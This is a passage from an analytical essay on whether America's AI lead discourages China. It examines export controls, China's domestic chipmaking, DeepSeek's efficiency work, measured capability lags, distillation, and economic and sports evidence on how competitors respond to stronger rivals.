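One detail in Johnson's account does suggest that the gap matters. Xi's speech in April 2025 was his first major intervention on AI in nearly seven years, and it came a few months after DeepSeek released R1, the first Chinese model that many people considered close to the frontier. If R1 convinced Beijing that AGI was within reach, Chinese ambition rose because the gap had narrowed. That would fit Harris and Vickers's model of a race, in which both sides work harder as they draw level. But R1 also made AI popular with Chinese businesses and consumers, which could explain Xi's interest even if the American lead played no part.

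### Being behind and being cut off

American policy has made the effect of the gap hard to isolate. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Washington came to see its rivalry with China as a race to AGI and settled on chips as the chokepoint for slowing China down. China has therefore been behind and short of chips at the same time, and a reaction to the shortage can easily be mistaken for a reaction to the gap.

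Being behind in chips and being unable to buy them give a laggard different reasons to act. A country that is merely behind can buy better chips from the frontrunner. According to Chan, China did this before 2023, when Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. A country that can't buy chips has to make them, smuggle them, rent them or do without.

Even the threat of being cut off can be enough to make a Chinese company choose a slower domestic chip. Suppose the company must commit to one supplier for several years. To use invented numbers, the American chip does 100 units of work and the Chinese chip does 60 at the same price, but a company that chose the American chip gets nothing if Washington stops the supply. Although the gap between the chips stays the same, the company should buy American if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 40%, and Chinese if it thinks the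 chance is higher.

### Export controls since 2022

US chip restrictions on China began before the present AI boom. The first Trump administration stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, from making Huawei's chips. It also blocked ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Biden administration went much further in October 2022 and again in 2023 by restricting exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

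Chan thinks these controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term. Chinese labs still stayed fairly close behind, probably through more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. They therefore responded both by trying harder and by getting around the rules. The restrictions explain the smuggling and renting better than the gap does, since a company that could buy the chips openly would have little reason to do either.

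Washington has since relaxed some of the limits. The best processor that Chinese buyers can now get under licence is Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders for it, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. He also thought China was probably "many years behind" in chipmaking.

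If Bessent is right, China is buying few of the better chips it is allowed to buy, even though it is far behind. This is hard to explain by the gap alone, but it makes sense if Beijing has decided that American supplies are unreliable or wants a domestic chip industry for its own sake. Bessent had a political reason to play down the sales, though, and the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in other countries, so they still wanted American computing power.

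On 16 November the Commerce Department moved against these rentals. Its new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, because its suspension of the ban was due to expire later that month.

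For the moment Beijing preferred to negotiate a deal about supplies. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia García Herrero, who thinks China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should hold off on restricting rare earths while it negotiates. Withholding those minerals would be a way to get a deal.

Trump has suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would keep China behind without cutting it off from American chips. China's reaction would be better evidence of how the gap affects its behavior than anything it has done since 2022.

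### What China spends

Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan compares this with Microsoft's AI investment of about $80 billion in 2025, and with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned in early 2026 to invest that year. The Chinese government also has a new $138 billion venture capital fund, but that isn't all for AI. One of its main targets is "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

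Alibaba's plan is too large for a company that has given up and much too small for one trying to match the Americans. The plan's size could mean either that the company is discouraged by the gap or that it sees more profit in adoption. Chan emphasises that Chinese companies have less capital and can't buy enough advanced chips, so extra money would buy them less computing power than it would buy an American rival. As in the contest models, that would reduce their computing work much more than their spending, even if they wanted to win just as much as before.

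Chinese companies haven't stopped competing. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, in which ten leading Chinese developers launched 16 models in September 2026. American companies launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants that month. Release counts don't measure quality, and a company can release many small models cheaply, but discouraged competitors would be unlikely to release this many.

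### Chips and lithography

Chan uses the Manhattan Project as a comparison for China's national effort to build an almost entirely domestic chip supply chain, from chip designs to chipmaking machines.

China's ambition to build its own chip industry is older than the American export controls. It founded Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000, which are now its two largest chip manufacturers, and in 2014 it set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chan thinks the American restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend processors in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips that year.

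Manufacturing is the main obstacle. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories must use older equipment and print each fine pattern in several steps, which raises costs and spoils more chips. The factories hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though Chan expects commercial use to be years away. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls.

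This is the clearest case of a laggard increasing its effort, and the restrictions explain it best. China was already behind in chips in 2014 and in 2021, but Chinese AI companies kept buying from Nvidia until the restrictions limited what they could buy. According to *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower*, many people in China told the physicist Steve Hsu that the American "chip war" had only helped Chinese companies. That is too strong, since the controls also held back Chinese AI developers, but it fits Chan's view that restrictions can slow Chinese AI now and speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

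Hsu also found "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, even if it didn't fully catch up. If officials share that confidence, they may be ignoring the American lead because they think it is small, and they might behave differently if they came to think it was large.

### DeepSeek's releases

DeepSeek has developed cheaper ways to run its models since R1 made it famous in early 2025. One, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, reduces the computing and memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has adopted it. DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors also make heavy use of designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, which saves computing power.

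Making models more efficient also takes effort, but it needs ingenuity more than chips. American companies do this too, though Chan thinks efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity", because Chinese developers are short of chips and capital. The restrictions therefore also explain much of this focus on efficiency. They don't explain why DeepSeek wants to build AGI, which is the company's own ambition. American developers accuse DeepSeek of distilling their models, but Chan thinks distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese researchers have published real innovations that American experts recognise.

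Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the files that let anyone run and modify them. This wins users abroad and helps spread AI, as Beijing wants. It may also be risky, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Chan cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and others, which found that Chinese models lag behind American ones in basic safety features, such as resistance to users who try to trick them into breaking their rules. The tests can't show why. Chinese companies may skip safety work to catch up, but they may also have less money for it, or regulators who care more about political content.

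### Beijing's plans

The government's plans are the best evidence that China follows its own course. The 2017 plan, AI Plus in 2025 and the five-year plan of March 2026 all call for using AI in industry. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that the five-year plan is the first since the American-led chip controls and the rise of today's AI models, but adds that the Chinese government has had ambitions in high technology for decades.

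In October 2026 the Party and the State Council issued guidelines with 19 measures. They call for wider adoption of AI Plus, technological self-reliance, and systems to monitor AI and respond to emergencies, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. The guidelines also aim to discourage speculative or duplicative investment. A government in an all-out race would probably tolerate some waste, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued several ways of making bomb fuel at once.

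Domestic aims explain China's emphasis on industry, while the controls help explain why self-reliance has become more urgent. The American lead seems to have had less influence on either. But Chan put that lead at "several months or more", so the record shows only that China kept to its plans when the gap was fairly modest. China might respond differently to a lead of several years, or to one that threatened the Party's survival.

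### The talks with Washington

China has also agreed to a new round of talks with the US on AI safety, which Trump and Xi arranged at their Beijing summit in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Officials held the first session in September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Later that month the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The next exchange was due in November. Before he left for China that month, Bessent said the exchange was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement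 in control and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

The results so far are modest. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety but gave little detail. The status of the dialogue was still unclear in early December, according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported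 that the two presidents were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

China is seeking a deal, but only on accidents and weapons. Nothing in the announcements would limit how fast either country develops AI. A shared fear of accidents probably explains part of China's interest. The talks, which began as part of the trade negotiations, also keep Beijing on good terms with a US president who can ease or tighten the chip controls.

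Chinese experts have rejected a slowdown. Kanchwala quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen as saying, in response to American calls to slow down, that "development is paramount". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who argue that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. The gap helps to explain this reaction, because a freeze would leave the United States ahead. The reason could also be simpler, since a government that wants AI in every factory would dislike a freeze even if China were level with the United States.

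### How an American project could change China's plans

Even if the American lead has little effect on China, an American announcement might affect it a lot. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China asking people about AI. Afterwards, he thought the country had plenty of skill but lacked the will and funding for an all-out push towards AGI. When he asked what might change that, most people said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile, state-led American project would change it fastest, especially if the project openly aimed at American dominance.

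Todd concluded that calls for an American Manhattan Project could easily defeat their own purpose. He thought that someone who wanted the United States to stay ahead would do better to keep quiet and hope that China didn't change course. If the US government started one anyway, he thought, it would need much stricter export controls.

His warning is about the announcement, not the size of the lead. Announcing a national project would show Beijing how much Washington valued AGI and how it intended to use it, before the project had widened the gap. The warning fits with Hadshar and Davidson's concern about centralisation and is compatible with the view that China has so far paid little attention to the gap.

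The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, raises a further problem for supporters of racing. They may be right that the United States would win, since nobody else is racing. But if the American effort prompted China to start, the United States might reach AGI only a year or two earlier, and Gwern asks what it would do while China caught up.

The evidence for Todd's warning is thin, since it rests on one suggestion from informal conversations. Events haven't tested it properly either, because Beijing has yet to see the United States start the kind of project that Todd's contacts had in mind. The Commission's proposal in 2024 and Energy Secretary Wright's talk of a "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025 didn't produce a visible Chinese crash programme for AGI. Trump's Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy and doesn't build AI. China's guidelines of October 2026 came out days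 after he announced it, probably too soon to be a response, and they continued existing policy.

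## Whether an AI lead lasts long enough to discourage a rival

China has kept to its own plans under a modest American lead, and nobody yet knows how it would respond to a lead that looked permanent. A lead gives a rival reason to stop if the rival believes it can't catch up, or if whoever reaches AGI first can keep the benefits permanently. On the evidence up to December 2026, neither condition clearly holds.

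### How far behind China is

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, has come from the United States. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Many newer measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so this comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries, though it misses closed Chinese models. Open models were about three months behind on average in Epoch AI's earlier count, and four months behind from January 2026 in its May 2026 update. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

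Two government bodies have also measured the gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4-Pro on a wider range of skills and found a lag of about eight months. CAISI (2026) later judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an American model six months older.

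In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used Epoch's method to place Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026.

| Who measured | Models | Skills | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
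| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap can depend more on the choice of tests than on the choice of model. On DeepSeek's own reported tests, V4-Pro was only about two months behind. In CAISI's results, it nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on contest mathematics but scored 44% on a private programming test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse.

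Kimi K3 shows how hard it can be to measure a lead. In May, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot had a model, K3, that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in in 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average. Amodei could therefore still have been right about hacking, even though K3 had nearly caught up at everyday work.

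### What the lag leaves out

These measurements give the time since American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, not the time China needs to reach today's American level. scaling01 also estimated that catch-up time, using Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model from April 2026. If the national trend continues, China would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. If the separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai continue, the match would come just under nine months after launch. Both forecasts rely on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

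Epoch AI's data support the same conclusion. The four-month lag it reported came with a gap of 8 index points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement.

None of these tests covers unreleased models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back even stronger models. The tests also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. It could therefore run far more copies even if the two countries' models were equally good.

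The gap seemed to be widening by late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best public American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47, and predicted that the lag would reach nine months. By scaling01's estimate, K3 was less than two months behind on the same index in July. Artificial Analysis changed its tests between the two comparisons, so the new tests may account for some of the widening.

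Beijing may see the US lead in AI as shrinking. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. But the chief executive of Z.ai has said the gap may be widening.

### A steady lag and a growing gap

China could stay exactly six months behind in time and still fall further behind in capability. One common measure of capability is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. According to scaling01, that length doubles about every four months for software work.

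Suppose the frontrunner's AI can now do 16-hour tasks, and the laggard reaches each level six months later. The table compares a year of steady progress with a year in which the frontrunner's AI starts to improve twice as fast, and the laggard's does the same six months later.

| | Frontrunner's tasks | Laggard's tasks | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 16 hours | 5.7 hours | 2.8 |
| In a year, still doubling every four months | 128 hours | 45 hours | 2.8 |
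| In a year, doubling every two months | 1,024 hours | 128 hours | 8 |

In the last row, the frontrunner's AI can do half a year of a person's work by itself, and the laggard's can do about three weeks. The laggard's AI is also much better than it was a year earlier. Whether the gap discourages the laggard depends on whether it cares more about its own progress or its rival's power.

### Why followers catch up cheaply

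In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three ways a developer could make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

A laboratory with less money could invent better methods than its rivals. Ho doubts this would be enough for it to catch up, because testing new methods takes a lot of computing power and the richest laboratories can also pay for the best researchers.

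A trailing rival could reproduce other people's methods. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with much less computing power. Knowing that a method works saves a follower from spending money on ideas that failed. But the leading laboratories copy too, and they keep advancing during the months a follower needs for a new training run.

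A follower could also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho thinks this probably helps followers the most, and it needs surprisingly little data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

Estimates of how much computing power better methods save vary widely. In one comparison, distillation cut the computing power needed for the first stage of training several-fold on a test of graduate-level science, but by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that the saving across a broad range of skills is several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but not close it. Some methods also save more in larger training runs, so the same method can help the leader more than the laggard.

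A shortage of chips also delays a laggard less when shared methods improve faster, even if the laggard discovers nothing itself. Suppose a laggard has a tenth of the frontrunner's computing power and never gets any more. If shared improvements cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level every year, the laggard will need about 25 months to match today's frontier. If they cut it to a tenth every year, the laggard will need 12 months.

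The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares China to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow in this way.

If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to learn from, so they might slow down as well. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could keep much of its lead while slowing down. This would work even if China weren't discouraged, as long as it depends on American work as much as the estimate suggests.

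Recent events give some support to that estimate. Z.ai has missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Neither company is giving up. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and Z.ai has released a redesigned smaller model in the meantime.

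A company that only copies the leader can stay close but can't get ahead. In the patent-race model where a laggard drops out if it can never take the lead, such a company would have no reason to continue. Chinese companies do continue, so they must either hope to overtake by other means or see value in coming second.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The frontrunner's lead could become much harder to close if AI did a large part of AI research. Better systems would then speed up the research, so whoever had the best system would improve fastest.

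Suppose both sides gain 1 point of capability a month and the laggard is 6 points behind. At 100 points, AI becomes good enough at research to quadruple its owner's pace. Six months after the frontrunner reaches that level, it has 124 points and the laggard has just reached 100. The gap has grown from 6 points to 24, but the lag is still six months because the laggard now speeds up as well.

The lag grows only if the laggard benefits less from the same AI. If a chip shortage meant that AI only doubled the laggard's pace, the laggard would reach 124 points a year after the frontrunner, and 148 points a year and a half after. A chip shortage could plausibly limit China in this way, because laboratories spend most of their computing power on experiments, and AI systems doing research would need to run experiments too. The frontrunner could also withhold its best models, leaving the laggard nothing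 to distil.

Ho thought in April 2026 that these gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though he expected that to change within a few years. Anthropic's trend is the best sign of an accelerating frontrunner. scaling01 found that Anthropic's models were improving by 25 index points a year, compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for both OpenAI and Moonshot. But Anthropic's figure drops to 18 without the estimated score for Mythos Preview, and a single very large model could produce such a jump without any help from AI systems doing research.

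There is also evidence against a runaway lead. OpenAI had powerful research tools, yet was improving no faster than Moonshot. Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster, so Chinese researchers already have some of the same help. The wider gap reported in November could be an early sign of feedback, but lost chips and blocked distillation explain it at least as well.

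### Whether second place is worthless

Even a lead that nobody can close matters less if the laggard can live well in second place. The claim that the laggard can't live well there usually rests on the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. In outline, the argument is that AGI would do most work, giving the leader enormous economic and technological superiority, which would then bring military superiority.

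Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would allow complete domination. They point out that a race needs a finish line and that there is no "GDP race", for example. If AGI brings no decisive advantage, losing is much less frightening, because the winner can't dominate all the other countries together, and those countries may catch up in time.

Mateusz, in an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two claims that people often confuse: that some possible AI might give a superpower a decisive advantage, and that the United States might be able to build it soon enough to justify the effort. The first could be true even if the second is false. A much stronger country can't always impose its will, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Modern states have technology thousands of years ahead of that of the people of North Sentinel Island,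 in the Bay of Bengal, but it hasn't given them a morally acceptable way to bring the islanders under their control.

These examples prove little. Nobody has tried very hard to conquer North Sentinel, and a government with fewer moral qualms could have done it easily. But China is a much harder target, and Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power apply to it. An American advantage might be enough to win a war with heavy losses without being decisive.

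Gwern lists some things the winner could do with a year's lead. It could launch massive cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects, bomb them, lobby the United Nations to ban rival systems, or share its AGI to buy China off. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% before Chinese AGI arrived. If both economies then grew at the same rate, the winner's economy would permanently be about a tenth larger than otherwise, which is a large gain but far short of world domination.

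A short lead can become permanent only if the frontrunner uses it to stop the laggard. If Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference included letting China build its own AGI, the race would no longer be winner-take-all. If the promise did not include that, China would have good reason to treat it as a threat.

### What each answer does to the laggard's incentives

Suppose AGI is worth 10 points a year to any state that has it, for the next 20 years. A laggard that builds AGI a year late gets 190 points instead of 200. Building it a year sooner is always worth 10 points, however far ahead the frontrunner is, so a wider lead gives the laggard no reason to try less.

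Now suppose the winner shuts everyone else out. The laggard gets nothing for arriving second, whether it is a month or ten years late. Staying in the race is worth 10 points on average if the laggard has a 5% chance of overtaking, but only 2 if it has a 1% chance, so a wider lead does discourage research in this case.

| | Laggard thinks it can still get ahead | Laggard thinks it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
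| Second place is valuable | It invests and copies, with little reason to gamble | It follows cheaply and concentrates on using AI |
| The winner takes everything | It races hard and may cut corners | It has little reason to continue its own research, but a strong reason to sabotage, attack or seek a deal |

China's behaviour in 2026 fits the top row best. Its companies copied and kept releasing models while its government pushed for wider use. Strong research feedback would move China towards the right-hand column, and a belief in decisive strategic advantage would move it to the bottom row. The argument that a wider lead discourages rivals depends on both, but by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, China would also have the most reason to attack under those conditions.

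## What people and firms do when they fall behind

No state has yet had to decide what to do about a rival with an unbeatable lead in AI, but economists have measured how students, athletes and companies respond to stronger rivals. This evidence matters because, as Drugov and Ryvkin showed, theory alone can't establish that weaker competitors try less.

### Effort against a stronger opponent

March and Sahm, in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested the effect on 192 students in Munich. Each student played 30 rounds against randomly chosen opponents. In every round, both players received 600 points and could spend some of them on lottery tickets for a single prize. The prize was worth 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points in the last ten. In half the sessions, each point bought one ticket. In the other half, one player in each pair got two tickets per point,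 and both players knew this.

Standard theory predicts that both players in an uneven pair will spend 11% less than players in an even pair. The table compares that prediction with the average number of points students spent after some practice.

| Prize | | Player in an even pair | Weaker player | Stronger player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 points | Theory | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| 200 points | Students | 60 | 54 | 59 |
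| 1,000 points | Theory | 250 | 222 | 222 |
| 1,000 points | Students | 260 | 191 | 259 |

Weaker players spent 10% less than evenly matched players when the prize was small and 27% less when it was large. The 10% drop is statistically significant only after March and Sahm adjust for differences between the students. Stronger players hardly cut back. March and Sahm suggest that stronger players feel they deserve to win, so losing would disappoint them more.

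A bigger advantage might make the stronger side relax. March and Sahm cite an experiment by Rockenbach and Waligora in which players twice as strong as their opponents kept up their effort, but both sides tried less when the ratio was four to one. They also cite an experiment by Fonseca in which both sides tried less at a ratio of only 7 to 3, though the prize was worth just 35 cents.

The weaker students also seemed to become less discouraged over time. When the prize was large, they spent an average of 155 points in the first three rounds and 230 in the last three. March and Sahm attribute the increase to learning, but the students also swapped roles halfway through. Those who played the weaker role first were more cautious, and cautious students spent less on the large prize anyway, so the swap could explain part of the increase.

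If states behaved like these students, a wider American lead would make China try somewhat less, but the United States wouldn't ease off in return unless its lead was very large. China wouldn't give up, since even with the large prize, the weaker students spent almost three-quarters as much as evenly matched ones.

### Playing against a superstar

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from golf. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport at the time. When Woods played, the others took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing. Brown found no evidence that riskier play or media attention caused the worse scores.

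An extra 0.8 strokes is small in a tournament where a professional usually takes around 280, and the effect may not be real. Connolly and Rendleman re-analysed the golf data in 2014 and argued that the result disappears after reasonable corrections. They added missing tournaments and allowed for conditions that affect every player at once. Bad weather, for example, can raise a hundred scores together, so those scores aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

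Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, got estimates close to Brown's original ones but couldn't rule out that Woods had no effect on other highly ranked players. They also found no robust superstar effect in women's golf, with Annika Sörenstam as the superstar, or in alpine skiing, with Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. In women's skiing, they found weak evidence that low-ranked competitors did better when Vonn raced. These results make golf a poor basis for predictions about China, though they don't prove that the effect is zero.

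The evidence from chess is stronger. In *The Queen's Gambit*, Bilen and Matros (2023) analysed more than two million moves from elite tournaments between 1962 and 2019. They measured how far each move fell short of the best one a computer could find, and compared positions of similar complexity. Players made more mistakes than expected when they faced one of five superstars, including Bobby Fischer and Magnus Carlsen.

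The superstar's presence also affected games between other players in the same tournament. When the superstar was only slightly better than the rest, those players made fewer mistakes, and those ranked just below the superstar improved most. When the superstar was far better, the top players made more mistakes. Bilen and Matros think a small gap encourages players because they can still hope to win the tournament. A large gap might therefore discourage a rival that a small gap would encourage.

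But mistakes in chess don't necessarily show a lack of effort, since players may be trying as hard as ever and lose their nerve. Similarly, a government that fell behind might make worse decisions under pressure without cutting its AI budget.

Darts shows the effect on each player more clearly, because opponents throw in turn at the same board and can't interfere with each other's throws. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) uses the partly random draw to compare close and lopsided pairings in 4,776 professional matches. The weaker player scored worse as the gap in skill grew, even when the gap was moderate. The stronger player scored slightly better, which is the opposite of what the discouragement story predicts. Brox and Goller attribute this to favourites feeling more pressure in close matches.

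Brox and Goller also found that a head start helped the weaker player without making the stronger one play worse, and that it helped more when the skill gap was larger. This fits the idea that narrowing a gap restores a laggard's effort. But in an auction experiment they cite, stronger bidders bid less aggressively when the rules favoured weaker ones. How a frontrunner responds when a laggard catches up may therefore depend heavily on the setting.

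### When a faster rival helps

Some athletes perform better against stronger rivals. *The Superstar Effect in 100-Meter Tournaments* (Hill, 2014) found that at major athletics events from 2007 to 2012, average sprinters ran faster and were more likely to set a personal record when Usain Bolt competed. The benefit was generally smaller for relatively fast runners. Part of the improvement may be due to the events themselves, since other sprinters would also have prepared hardest for the meetings that attracted Bolt.

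Swimmers also seem to benefit from competition in the next lane, but it's less clear whether faster or slower neighbours help. Yamane and Hayashi's *Peer effects of swimmers* (2012) reported that people swim faster beside fast neighbours. The published version, *Peer Effects among Swimmers* (2015), emphasised slower neighbours instead and concluded that being chased improves performance. According to Bilen and Matros, the effect appears in freestyle, where swimmers can see the next lane, but not in backstroke, where they mostly can't. The published finding is about a frontrunner with a visible pursuer, so it's better evidence that China's progress spurs on the Americans than that an American lead spurs on China.

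Bottan and Bernhardt (2024), in *Small Fish in a Big Pool*, found the opposite among American club swimmers. Clubs rank swimmers within age groups, so a child who moves up a group drops in rank without having become any slower. After the move, swimmers were significantly slower on average. The change was largest among the middling and best swimmers and not significant in the bottom third. Perhaps swimmers used to doing badly had less to lose. If so, a China used to second place might also react less to a widening gap.

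The sports results conflict less once we consider what a competitor who is behind can still achieve. A sprinter with no chance of beating Bolt can still set a personal record, and a faster rival may help, but a darts player who loses the match is eliminated. China is more like the sprinter if it mainly wants useful AI, and a strong American industry to learn from could then raise its effort. If it expects the winner to take everything, it is more like the darts player, and a wide American lead could discourage it.

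Golf is a mixed case because it pays prizes for many places. Babington and colleagues describe a model in which one player becomes so dominant that the other two compete only for second prize. Those two keep trying because each still has the other to beat. If China had no hope of overtaking the United States, it might likewise keep working to stay ahead of everyone else.

### Companies that trail

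Companies resemble AI developers more than athletes do, because their work lasts for years and they can learn from each other. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) studied computer disk drive makers between 1971 and 1988, when they competed to store more data in a given space. It found that firms behind the technological leader innovated more than the leader did.

Rapid progress by a laggard is the opposite of what discouragement would produce, but it can happen without extra effort. A firm with an outdated product has more room to improve, and it can adopt what the leader has already shown to work. Chinese AI developers benefit from American work in a similar way. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of how hard a laggard is trying.

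In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) used detailed data on research programmes at ten large pharmaceutical companies to test whether the companies were racing each other. If they were, each company's spending should have responded to its rivals' spending. They found only a weak connection after accounting for scientific opportunities that attracted all the companies at once. They also found that a company's research tended to be more productive when its rivals were successful, which suggests that knowledge spread between them.

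Drug companies are a precedent for the view that China follows its own plans. Two competitors can both increase their spending because a field has become promising, and an observer can easily mistake this for a race. The comparison is limited because several companies can sell different drugs for the same disease, so a company that comes second may still earn a good return.

People can also respond by staying out of a contest. Bilen and Matros report that Archak found this on Topcoder, a website where programmers compete to solve technical problems for prizes. Contestants there tended to avoid contests with superstars. Studies that observe only entrants will miss this. Bilen and Matros also cite research by Boudreau and colleagues on programming contests, in which tougher competition made weaker programmers do worse and stronger programmers do better.

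If weaker competitors tend to drop out and strong ones tend to work harder, China's response to falling behind depends on which kind it is. China is a few months behind the frontier and has many skilled researchers, so it seems closer to the strong programmers than to the weak ones.

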